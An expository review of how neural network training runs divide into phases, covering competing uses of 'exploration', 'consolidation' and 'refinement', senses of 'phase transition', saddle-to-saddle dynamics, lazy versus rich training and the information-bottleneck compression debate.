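# Phases of neural network training: exploration, consolidation and refinement

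## What counts as a phase of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs are close to the ones its builders want. The weights change at an uneven pace, so researchers have divided training runs into phases. A phase is a stretch of a run in which some measured quantity behaves in one way, and it begins and ends when that behaviour changes. One loose description divides a run into three phases: exploration, consolidation and refinement. These terms come from separate lines of work that measure different things, not from a single theory, and two groups have used "exploration" for opposite ends of a run.

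### The parts of a training run

Write the weights as a long list $w = (w_1, \dots, w_{N_p})$. For each training example $k$, a number $l_k$ says how far the network's output lies from the right answer. For a language model it is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The average over all $N$ examples is the loss:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} l_k$$

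The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the other way lowers it. Computing the gradient over all the data is too expensive to do at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random sample instead, a minibatch $\mu$, and changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = -\alpha \, \frac{\partial L^{\mu}}{\partial w_i}$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Each minibatch differs a little from the whole dataset, so every step has some noise. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. A random number called the seed fixes the starting weights, the order of the examples or both, so two runs with the same settings but different seeds take different paths. Researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so they can take new measurements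 later.

Training accuracy is the share of training examples the network gets right, and test accuracy is the share it gets right on examples held back from training. A network can score perfectly on the training set by memorising it and still fail on the test set.

Between input and output, the network turns each input into a vector of internal activations, its representation of that input. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, describe such vectors by how their variance spreads over different directions. If direction $i$ carries a share $p_i$ of the variance, the effective rank is

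$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Variance spread evenly over 100 directions gives an effective rank of 100, and variance that all lies along one direction gives 1.

### Typical curves

The most familiar training curve falls fast and then slowly. Feng and Tu (2021), in *Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The loss dropped quickly until the network classified nearly all the training images correctly, and then kept falling much more slowly.

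In other runs the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, observed a series of these plateaus and drops in a tiny network that must compress six input features into two internal dimensions. Each drop coincided with a rearrangement of the weights. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) links such drops in larger networks to learning new capabilities.

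The third curve shows the gap between training and test accuracy. Training accuracy reaches its maximum early, while test accuracy stays poor for a long time before rising. This pattern is called grokking. The standard example is modular addition, where the network receives two numbers and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number such as 113.

### Exploration, consolidation, refinement

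Feng and Tu call the two parts of their fast-then-slow curve "fast learning" and "exploration", and they characterise them by more than the slope of the loss. At a given point in the run they take the gradients $g^{\mu}$ that many different minibatches would produce and compute an alignment $R$ and an activity $A$:

$$R = \langle \hat g^{\mu} \cdot \hat g^{\nu} \rangle_{\mu,\nu}, \qquad A = \langle \|g^{\mu}\|^2 \rangle_{\mu}$$

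Here $\hat g$ is the gradient scaled to length one, so $R$ is the average cosine of the angle between the gradients of two minibatches. $R is high when the minibatches pull the weights in similar directions and near zero when the directions are unrelated. $A$ is the average squared length of the gradients, and $\sigma_\lambda^2$ measures how much the minibatch gradients vary along the average gradient, relative to its size. During fast learning, $R$ is clearly positive, $A$ is large and $\sigma_\lambda^2$ is about 1. Around the time the training error vanishes, $R$ drops to about zero, $A$ shrinks and $\sigma_\lambda^2$ rises far above 1. The weights then drift, which Feng and Tu interpret as exploration of a region full of solutions.

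The name "exploration" is debatable given their own numbers. The total variance of the gradient noise, which they describe as the total search activity, is much higher during fast learning than during the later "exploration" phase. The noise has about the same shape in both phases, with 90% of it in roughly 110 of 900 directions. So the later phase differs in having little overall direction, not in searching more.

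When Feng and Tu trained on 4,000 MNIST images with some of the labels replaced by random ones, the same method gave four phases.

- In epochs 0 to 10 the network learned the correctly labelled images. Their gradients agree with one another and add up, while those of the mislabelled images mostly cancel. Test error fell.
- From epoch 10 to 70 hardly anything moved. The average gradients from the two groups of images had become similar in size and pointed in almost opposite directions.
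- Around epoch 70 the two gradients came into line. The network found a way to fit both groups, and by epoch 200 the training error was zero. The test error had gone up.
- After that the weights drifted slowly, as in the clean case, with test error stuck at a high level.

Test error reached its lowest point at nearly the same time whatever the share of wrong labels, but fitting all the training data took longer as that share grew. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes the same broad order in 2020 work by Liu and colleagues, where correct labels also dominate first and the network memorises the wrong ones later. But the number of phases rose from two to four when only the labels changed, so the count depends on the data as well as the network.

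Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, put exploration at the start. They date the shift from "sensitive exploration to stable refinement" by how the network responds to tiny changes in its weights and by changes in its neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how an update on one example changes the output on another. This need not contradict Feng and Tu's account, because a run can be committed to one region of solutions and still drift within it. Zhou and colleagues' refinement may therefore overlap a good deal with Feng and Tu's exploration. There is no reason to expect the two boundaries at the same step, though, because Zhou and colleagues' marks the end of the sensitivity and Feng and Tu's marks the end of the training errors.

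Papers also use "consolidation" in different senses. Li and colleagues describe "anisotropic consolidation" in the third phase of pretraining, the long initial training of a language model on general text. They mean that the variance of the representations concentrates along a few dominant directions and the effective rank falls. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, use the word for an abrupt early change in which a model with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time, moves from letter fragments to whole words.

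The phase called "refinement" always comes late, but papers differ on what happens during it. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) reports a "discovery phase", in which accuracy on simple rule-following tasks rises sharply, and a "refinement phase", in which accuracy is stable. On two of the three tasks, the gradient in the refinement phase keeps spiking to between ten and a thousand times its baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the stable refinement that Zhou and colleagues describe. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025), the network "refines its internal representations" during a slow second phase, which is when it develops its ability to generalise.

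| Source | Word | Quantity behind it | Place in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | exploration, then refinement | response to tiny weight changes; change in the tangent kernel | early, then late |
| Feng and Tu | exploration | alignment and size of minibatch gradients | late, once training error is near zero |
| Li and colleagues | consolidation | spread of variance in representations | third phase of pretraining |
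| Hong and Hong | consolidation | word length and vocabulary of generated text | early and abrupt |
| *State Propagation Also Satisfies* | refinement | accuracy and gradient size | after accuracy levels off |
| *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* | refinement | compression of internal representations | after a quick fit to the training data |

### What "phase transition" can mean

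Many of these works call a boundary between phases a "phase transition". The term comes from physics, and in machine learning it has at least three senses, which commit an author to very different claims.

In thermodynamics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale behaviour of a system with very many interacting parts. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of boiling water. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity one varies, and density is the order parameter, a number that differs between the two phases and jumps at the boiling point. The jump exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the same quantities usually change smoothly in finite systems. The evidence for a transition is therefore that the change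 gets sharper as the system grows, and one steep curve from one network cannot show this.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for a transition in this sense in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, and they offer much more evidence than most users of the term. They used modular addition, treating the modulus $p$ as the system size and holding the network fixed. The control parameter was the share of all possible sums in the training set. The order parameter was the log of the ratio between the variance in the top five directions of the representations and the variance in the rest. They ran 13 values of $p$ and ten training shares with 50 seeds each. The change sharpened as $p$ grew, and the curves of a test statistic for different $p$ crossed at a common training share of about 0.39, as they should if there is a real transition. The fluctuations between seeds also kept growing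 with $p$, whereas in a smooth crossover they would level off. However, this comparison tested only one simple formula for levelling off, and the data did not settle whether the transition is continuous or a true jump.

The second sense comes from dynamical systems theory, where a transition is a change in how a process behaves over time or as a parameter varies. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) derives a critical learning rate for a simple model, $\eta_{\text{crit}} = 2/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ measures the curvature at the start of training. The loss falls throughout training if the learning rate is below this value, but does not fall monotonically if it is above. This change becomes perfectly sharp in a limit of very wide networks, so it also satisfies much of the thermodynamic definition. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to a single training run. In their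 "dynamical transition", the weights move from near one critical point, where the gradient is zero, to near another. They distinguish this from a Bayesian phase transition, in which the most probable weights given the data switch from one region to another as the number of training examples grows. Neither kind of transition implies the other. In their toy model, the Bayesian transition from a pentagon of weights to a hexagon occurs at 600 to 700 examples, but they never observed SGD moving from the pentagon to the hexagon.

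In its loosest sense, "phase transition" covers any S-shaped curve. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a period with an inflection in the loss, after which the loss does not return to chance level. After explaining the physics, Arnold and colleagues use a similarly loose definition for their own measurements: a sudden shift in behaviour as any control parameter changes, including the training epoch.

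Much confusion comes from using results about phases in the strict sense to support claims about phases in the loose sense. In the strict results, the control parameter is the amount of training data or the learning rate, not training time. Bi and colleagues measured their order parameter in the final regime of each run, so they found a boundary between settings that end in different states. Their result does not show at which step a given run crosses over, or whether it does so abruptly.

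### Four tests for a boundary

Since nearly any curve has a bend in it somewhere, a proposed boundary between phases needs more support than a bend. Four tests are useful:

1. Something other than the loss dates the boundary.
2. The boundary recurs across seeds.
3. It survives a change of metric and of time axis.
4. It predicts how the run responds to an intervention.

Dating the phases with an independent measurement avoids circularity, because a loss curve that defines the phases cannot also be the evidence for them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly argues that when only test accuracy changes during grokking, the transition may be a property of the benchmark. Feng and Tu's alignment $R$ does well on this test because it tracks the gradients' behavior. Passing this test alone is weak evidence, however, since anyone who measures enough statistics will find one that changes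 at a convenient time.

The same phases recur across training runs less often than one might hope. Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks with different seeds on each of several tasks, recorded 14 statistics of the weights during training, and fitted a model that sorts the checkpoints into a small number of hidden states. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, all 40 runs passed through the same states in the same order. On modular addition, the runs took several routes, and some converged thousands of epochs before others. This variation depended more on the set-up than on the task, because image networks also became sensitive to the seed without their usual stabilising parts. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that averaging over seeds treats the differences between them as noise. For modular addition, averaging would hide the different routes and convergence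 times.

A smooth exponential decay, $e^{-t/\tau}$, shows why the third test is needed. Plotted against time, it has no inflection, but plotted against the logarithm of time, it is S-shaped and steepest at $t = \tau$. Hong and Hong looked for their jump on a linear axis for this sort of reason, though their result comes from one small model and is weak evidence.

Of the tests for a phase boundary, intervention is the hardest to pass by accident. Feng and Tu used their four phases to predict that wrong labels are best removed in the second, because the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images are then furthest apart. At that point they discarded every image whose loss was above a threshold and continued training. This recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the bad labels, even when 80% of the labels were random. Stopping training at the same point worked about as well, which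 weakens the case for the cleaning method but not for the boundary, since both remedies depend on the timing.

An intervention can also show that a boundary between phases is optional. Hu and colleagues took networks that grok, added normalisation layers, which control the scale of the activations, and made a few other stabilising changes. The delay between memorising and generalising became much shorter. The long delay usually seen in these networks is therefore due in large part to how people set up the experiment, and anyone who considers it a necessary stage of learning has to explain why these changes nearly eliminate it.

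## Why gradient descent produces plateaus and jumps in solvable models

At least some plateaus, then, depend on choices people make before training starts. For a few small models, researchers can calculate when a plateau will occur, how long it will last and what ends it. The simplest of these models has no nonlinearity, and the length of its plateaus depends on the strength of the patterns in the data and the size of the starting weights.

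### A network of two matrices

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network that multiplies its input $x$ by two weight matrices in turn, giving the output $W_2 W_1 x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training two is a nonlinear process because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other.

They made three simplifications. The first is a learning rate so small that training can be treated as continuous motion, a limit known as gradient flow. Gradient flow has no minibatch noise and never overshoots, and nearly all the theorems in this area assume it. The second is that the inputs are "whitened", meaning their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. All the information in the training set then lies in the correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition, a standard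 tool of linear algebra, splits these correlations into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$. If the inputs were animals and the outputs their properties, a strong pattern might separate birds from fish and a weaker one robins from canaries.

The third simplification is a special start, in which each pattern passes through its own direction in the hidden layer. The patterns then do not interact, and two numbers describe each of them: $b$, the weight from the pattern into the hidden layer, and $c$, the weight from there to the output. These obey

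$$\tau \frac{db}{dt} = c\,(s - bc), \qquad \tau \frac{dc}{dt} = b\,(s - bc)$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. The bracket is the remaining error. The factor in front of it is the other layer's weight, so $b$ can grow quickly only once $c$ has some size, and the reverse. Write $a = bc$ for the amount of the pattern that the network has learned. The product rule gives $\tau\, da/dt = (b^2 + c^2)(s - a)$. If $b$ and $c$ start out equal they stay equal, and then

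$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

This is the equation of a population that grows exponentially until it runs short of food. Its solution is an S-curve,

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value. Setting $a = s/2$ gives the time at which the curve reaches half its final height:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s - a_0}{a_0}$$

The rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the final height takes $(\tau/2s)\ln 81$, which does not depend on $a_0$. With $\tau = 1$, this is about 0.73 for a pattern of strength 3 and 2.20 for a pattern of strength 1.

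| Start $a_0$ | Strength $s$ | Half height at | 10 to 90 per cent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 3.45 | 2.20 |
| 0.000001 | 3 | 2.49 | 0.73 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 6.91 | 2.20 |

Making the initial value $a_0$ a thousand times smaller lengthens the plateau but doesn't change how long the jump takes. It also moves the two jumps further apart. With $a_0 = 0.001$, the gap between the stronger pattern reaching 90 per cent and the weaker one reaching 10 per cent is 0.65 time units. With $a_0 = 0.000001$, it is 2.96. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, it starts at about 5, drops to 0.5, stays there during the gap and then drops to zero.

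Learning continues during the plateau. For the pattern of strength 1, $a$ grows about 7.4-fold per unit of time from the beginning, but the loss hardly changes because $a$ is still tiny compared with $s$.

The steps disappear from the total loss if the data contain many patterns of similar strength. For example, patterns of strengths 3 and 2.5 that start from 0.001 reach half their final size at times 1.33 and 1.56. Each takes more than 0.7 units of time to rise, so the two jumps merge. The total loss can therefore fall smoothly even if the network learns every pattern in a jump. This means that a smooth loss curve doesn't contradict the theory, but it also makes the theory hard to refute with the loss curve of a large model.

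Saxe and colleagues tested how much the special start matters by simulating linear networks from small random weights, on 32 input patterns with 1,000 output features each. The curves were close to the formula, with some delay because the patterns now competed. A network with tanh activations, an S-shaped nonlinearity, behaved much like the linear one, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the task.

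### From saddle to saddle

The plateaus and drops can also be explained geometrically. The point where every weight is zero is a saddle point, because the gradient there is zero but the loss falls if the weights grow along any of the patterns. Another saddle lies where the network has fully learned the strongest pattern and none of the others. Near a saddle, a small displacement $\varepsilon$ in the steepest escape direction grows like $\varepsilon e^{\mu t}$, where $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss curves downwards, so escape takes a time of about $(1/\mu)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The logarithm in the half-height formula comes from this escape time. On this account, known as saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the loss plateaus while the network is near a saddle and drops as it moves to the next one.

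In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) asked whether this happens without the special start. They took linear networks with any number $L$ of weight matrices, drew the starting weights at random, multiplied them by a factor $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ shrink to zero. They proved that gradient flow leaves the origin and approaches a saddle where every weight matrix has rank one, so the network behaves as if each layer had a single neuron. The proof assumes that one pattern is strictly stronger than the rest. The result holds with certainty for up to three matrices and with a probability of at least one half for more.

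After that first passage, the network is conjectured to move to a saddle of rank two, then one of rank three, and so on until it fits the data. One obstacle to a proof is that the weights are no longer random when they reach the second saddle, so they might approach it along a direction that leaves them stuck there. Another is that in networks with more than two matrices, the later saddles have a different local shape from the one at the origin. The simulations support the conjecture. A network with four matrices, trained to complete a 10-by-10 table of rank three, showed three plateaus.

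Depth makes the plateaus much more sensitive to the size of the starting weights. With two matrices, the escape time grows like $\ln(1/\alpha)$ as the initial scale $\alpha$ shrinks, but with $L > 2$ matrices it grows like $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$. With four matrices, making the starting weights ten times smaller makes the first plateau about a hundred times longer.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, cite Kunin and co-authors (2025) among the researchers who suspect that this picture extends beyond linear networks and is universal. Zhang, Saxe and Latham's framework measures complexity in units, which are neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that slide over an image) or attention heads, depending on the network. Two parts of the framework are general theorems.

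- Take a narrow network at a point where its gradient is zero. Add a copy of one of its units and divide the outgoing weight between the copy and the original. The wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. So the loss landscape of a wide network contains the stationary points of all the narrower ones, and under mild conditions these are saddles unless they already fit the data as well as possible.
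- Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and so remain identical under gradient flow. A wide network can therefore act like a narrow one for a long time.

These theorems prove that the saddles and the paths between them exist, but not that training follows the paths. To argue that it does, Zhang and colleagues analyze two-layer networks, partly with heuristic arguments, and find two causes of plateaus. In linear networks, the cause is that patterns in the data differ in strength. By the time the strongest pattern has grown to a size of order one, the next strongest has reached about $\varepsilon^{1 - s_2/s_1}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the starting weights and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two greatest strengths. With strengths 3 and 1, this is about 0.01 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 0.0001 for $\varepsilon = 0.000001$, so smaller starting weights bring training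 closer to learning strictly one pattern at a time. Patterns of equal strength are learned in the same jump. In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, the cause is random differences in the units' starting sizes, because units that start larger grow sooner.

How the weights are parametrised can change the number of jumps. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) restates a result about linear attention, which is attention without its usual normalising function. With one parametrisation, the loss has two sets of stationary points and falls in a single sharp drop. With another, it has $2^d$ sets, one for every subset of $d$ directions in the data, and the model learns the directions one at a time, in decreasing order of eigenvalue. Training might end while such a model is still near a saddle, before it has learned its more complex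 features.

The time needed to leave a plateau can also depend on the structure of the task. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* considers functions that depend on only a few of their $d$ inputs and assigns each one a "leap", roughly the largest number of new inputs that the network has to learn at once. The function $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 1, because each term adds only one new input, while $x_1x_2x_3$ alone has leap 3. The paper's main conjecture is that training time grows like $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, that is roughly ten thousand steps for the first function and a million for the second. The paper proves a version of this for two-layer networks, a restricted class of functions and Gaussian data, with extra assumptions about how SGD is run. Unlike most such results, the proof applies to SGD itself rather than to gradient flow.

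### Lazy and rich training

Large starting weights can remove the plateaus altogether. The reason involves the neural tangent kernel. For a network with output $f(x)$ and weights $w_i$, it is

$$K(x, x') = \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_i}$$

If the loss is half the average squared error, gradient flow changes the output on any input $x$ at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} K(x, x_k)\,\big(f(x_k) - y_k\big)$$

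where $y_k$ is the right answer for example $k$. So $K(x, x_k)$ says how strongly an error on example $k$ moves the output on $x$. In general $K$ changes as the weights change. If it stays constant, this equation is linear, and each component of the error shrinks exponentially from the first moment. There is nothing to wait for, so there is no initial plateau.

In the two-matrix model, the kernel of a single pattern is $b^2 + c^2$, the factor that multiplies the error. For a pattern of strength 1 and the earlier small balanced start, with $b = c \approx 0.032$, the kernel grows a thousandfold, from 0.002 to 2, and the plateau is the time this growth takes. If training starts from $b = 10$ and $c = 0$ instead, the output again starts near zero, but the kernel is already 100. To learn the pattern, $c$ only has to rise to about 0.1. Gradient flow keeps $b^2 - c^2$ constant, so $b$ hardly moves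 and the kernel ends at 100.02. The error falls like $e^{-100t}$ and halves within 0.007 time units, whereas the output from the small start takes 3.45 to reach half its final value.

Researchers call training "lazy" when the kernel and the network's internal features stay almost fixed, as they do when the weights start large, and "rich" when learning changes them substantially. A wide network with large weights also trains lazily, because its many weights can together fit the data while each changes only a little relative to its size.

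Jacot and colleagues made the boundary precise for deep linear networks with $n$ neurons in every hidden layer and starting weights of variance $n^{-\gamma}$. For $\gamma < 1$, a wide network starts close to a perfect solution and far from every saddle. For example, with two matrices and $\gamma = 1/2$, the distance to the nearest solution shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ while the distance to the nearest saddle grows like $n^{1/4}$. For $\gamma > 1$, the reverse is true, and the network starts close to a saddle. They also trained networks with four matrices and widths of 10, 100 and 1,000. As the width grew, the plateaus disappeared in the lazy regime ($\gamma < 1$), became longer for $\gamma > 1$ and stayed roughly the same length at the boundary $\gamma = 1$.

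Lazy training is fast, but it can fail to find simple structure. When the task was to fill in a 30-by-30 table of rank one from 20 per cent of its entries, lazy networks did no better on the missing entries than a network that always outputs zero, and sometimes did worse. Networks that started near the saddle brought the error close to zero. Starting near the saddle thus produces plateaus, but it also leads training through simple solutions first. The regimes are sharply divided only in the limit of infinite width. A real model has finite width, so it can be closer to one regime without belonging fully to either.

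### Networks with ReLU units

Most practical networks are nonlinear. A common nonlinearity is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Theory for these networks is much more limited. According to Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, earlier proofs for deep nonlinear networks all relied on an equivalence with linear ones. They analysed how a deep ReLU network with small starting weights leaves the saddle at the origin. In the best escape direction, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times any other. This guarantees only a mild tendency towards rank one in the deeper layers, since the guaranteed factor is just 2 at layer 16. The result covers the first escape, not the later plateaus that experimenters see in such networks.

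In *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks*, Wang and Ma (2023) followed a whole training run from the random start to the end, but only for very simple data. Their training set has two distinct points, one labelled positive and the other negative, separated by a small angle $\Delta$. The positive point occurs $p$ times as often as the negative one, with $p\cos\Delta > 1$. The network has two layers and fixed output weights, with half of its neurons contributing positively to the output and half negatively. Under gradient flow, the run has four phases.

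1. The neurons quickly sort themselves. Those that vote positive and remain active turn towards the average of the data weighted by label, and those that vote negative and remain active gather in another direction. More than half of all neurons switch off for good.
2. Because the positive point is more common, the active positive neurons respond to both points, and the network calls everything positive. Its training accuracy stays at $p/(1+p)$, the share of positive examples, for a long time and then jumps to 100 per cent.
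3. The positive neurons stop responding to the negative point. Each group now deals with one label, and the network is close to one with only two neurons.
4. All active negative neurons begin to respond to the positive point at the same moment. After that no neuron switches on or off again, and the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

In their numerical example, $p$ is 4 and the angle is 12 degrees, which puts the plateau at 80 per cent accuracy. Accuracy stays flat while the loss keeps falling, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the output, which has yet to change on the negative point. This is a different kind of plateau from the one in the linear network. Its length is proportional to $p/(\kappa_2^2\Delta^2)$, where $\kappa_2$ is the scale of the fixed output weights, so halving the angle makes the plateau four times as long. The formula does not include $\kappa_1$, the initial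 scale of the trained weights. Changing $\kappa_1$ changes the length of the plateau in the linear network but cannot remove this one.

The theorems assume that $\kappa_1/\kappa_2$ is at most of order $\Delta^8$, which at 12 degrees is about 0.000004 times an unspecified constant. When Wang and Ma added random noise to the two points, simulations still showed similar phases. No proof covers varied data, trainable output weights or more than two layers. The number of phases, four, also depends on their choice to start a new phase whenever a group of neurons switches on or off.

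### Large starting weights with weight decay

Weight decay can eventually move a network with large starting weights out of lazy training. It adds a penalty to the loss, $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls every weight towards zero. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, studied its effect on a two-layer ReLU network with a single number as input and large starting weights. They describe three stages: fitting, compression and condensation. During condensation, many neurons come to share the same direction and act as one.

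In the fitting stage, the kernel $K$ is large and nearly constant, and the network fits the data quickly. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit and leaves a small error of about $-\lambda K^{-1}y$. In the compression stage, the weights shrink. The kernel is made of products of weights, so it shrinks like $e^{-2\lambda t}$ and the error grows like $e^{2\lambda t}$. The error makes each neuron rotate towards a nearby direction in which its output would do most to correct the error, and this pull strengthens as the error grows. In the condensation stage, the neurons' sizes have settled, and their directions draw together exponentially fast.

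In the main experiment, with 200 neurons and four training points, the loss on the data reached its minimum at epoch 447. The neurons' sizes settled by about epoch 16,000, while their directions were still scattered. By epoch 80,000, the neurons had formed tight groups. The test loss also fell late, which is a form of grokking and fits the view that grokking is a late change from lazy to rich training.

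The three stages are not equally well supported. Xu and colleagues proved that the relative change in the kernel during the fitting stage goes to zero as the width goes to infinity. Their theorem on compression assumes that no neuron switches on or off for any training point. For condensation, they assume that this holds at all later times, that each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are exactly balanced, and that the directions that attract the neurons drift slowly. They did not prove that a run ever meets these conditions, though their simulation suggests that it comes close. The neurons also do not always settle on the directions of the true function, and in further experiments they formed more groups than the function needed. A small transformer trained with strong weight decay also developed aligned rows in its attention weights and did better on combinations it had not seen, but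 no theory covers that case yet.

Together with the small-start results, this work shows that the order of "finding structure" and "fitting the data" depends on the scale of the starting weights, which is a problem for any fixed list of phases. From small weights, neurons align before the network fits the data, whereas from large weights with weight decay, they align long after it. Both routes end in condensed solutions.

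### Attention in a one-layer transformer

Language models use the transformer, a network in which each token draws information from other tokens through attention. For each token, attention computes a weight for each of the others and uses these weights to average their embeddings, the vectors that represent them. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, ICML 2026) analysed how these weights develop during training in a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

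In their artificial language, the next token repeats the current one with probability $\lambda$ (here a property of the data, not a penalty) and otherwise is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. One token is frequent and the others are rare, with almost equal frequencies. The network starts with small weights and learns by gradient flow, and the calculations take the limit of unlimited data and very long sequences.

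At the start of training, the gradient for the attention weights is zero to leading order, because it makes no difference which tokens the network attends to while the embeddings carry no information. The embeddings and output weights grow first, along a single direction determined by the token frequencies. This brings the network towards a saddle where the probability it predicts for each token equals that token's overall frequency, whatever the context. Near the saddle, the attention weights grow exponentially along an unstable direction, and all tokens begin to attend to the frequent one (the "focus"). The growing attention in turn pushes the embedding of the frequent token and those of the rare tokens in opposite directions, and the rare tokens attend less to the frequent one (the "dilution").

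The network can now distinguish the frequent token from the rest but cannot distinguish the rare tokens from each other. If the rare tokens' frequencies were exactly equal, the network could stay at this point, because nothing in the linearised equations would push it away. A small difference $\delta$ between the frequencies creates an escape direction with a growth rate of order $\delta$, so the plateau should last longer when the frequencies are closer. Chen, Lin and colleagues worked out this last step for a vocabulary of three tokens. The escape opens a new direction for the embeddings, and the next cycle can begin from there.

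In simulations with four tokens, with frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, attention to the most frequent token rose between steps 350 and 550 and then fell for the other three. The pattern repeated as the network learned the second token and continued until training ended. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the same small architecture behaved similarly. In one test sequence, the token "continue" attended mainly to whitespace for a time, lost that focus and finally attended to itself.

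The theorems describe the network only near each saddle within one cycle. Chen, Lin and colleagues observed the network travelling from one saddle to the next along the expected path, and simulations support the hypothesis that the cycle repeats. Their transformer has only one layer and one attention head, and it lacks the normalisation layers used in practical models. In a large language model, many heads across many layers learn at the same time. No theorem yet shows whether their separate cycles would align to produce phases of the whole run or combine into a smooth curve, as patterns of similar strength do in the linear network.

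## The claim that networks fit first and compress later

The solvable models leave open whether a deep network as a whole passes through phases. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) proposed that it does, first spending a short phase fitting the labels and then a much longer one discarding details of the input that the labels do not depend on. They believed that this discarding is largely why deep networks do not overfit. Their proposal started a dispute over whether the discarding happens and what they had measured.

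### Mutual information and the bottleneck

The entropy $H(X)$ of a random quantity $X$ is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify its value. Picking out one of 4,096 equally likely inputs takes 12 questions, so its entropy is 12 bits. The mutual information between the input $X$ and a layer's activations $T$ is the amount by which knowing $T$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$:

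$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T)$$

If every input produces different activations, $T$ identifies the input and $I(X;T)$ is 12 bits. If $T$ only shows which half of the inputs $X$ belongs to, $I(X;T)$ is 1 bit. Mutual information depends on which inputs can be distinguished, not on how far apart their activations are, so two inputs whose activations differ only in the tenth decimal place still count as fully distinct.

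The information bottleneck, which Tishby and co-authors had introduced in 1999, defines a good representation as one that keeps information about the correct label $Y$ and drops the rest. It minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the label is worth. For any given amount of information about the input, there is a maximum amount that $T$ can hold about the label. These maxima form a curve, the bottleneck bound.

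### The original experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on 12 binary inputs, which give 4,096 possible patterns. The rule the networks had to learn split the patterns almost evenly, so the label carried about one bit. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2 and used the tanh activation, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To estimate the mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated two activation vectors as identical if each neuron's output fell into the same bin in both.

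They then plotted each layer as a point in the "information plane", with $I(X;T)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(T;Y)$ on the vertical one. They followed these points through training in 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples. The points rose for a few hundred epochs as the layers gained information about the label, then moved left for thousands of epochs as the layers lost information about the input. The points ended close to the bottleneck bound.

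Information about the label mostly kept growing during the second phase when the training set held 85 per cent of the patterns, but shrank when it held only 5 per cent. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this overfitting largely to the compression itself, so even in their own results compression helped only when there was enough data.

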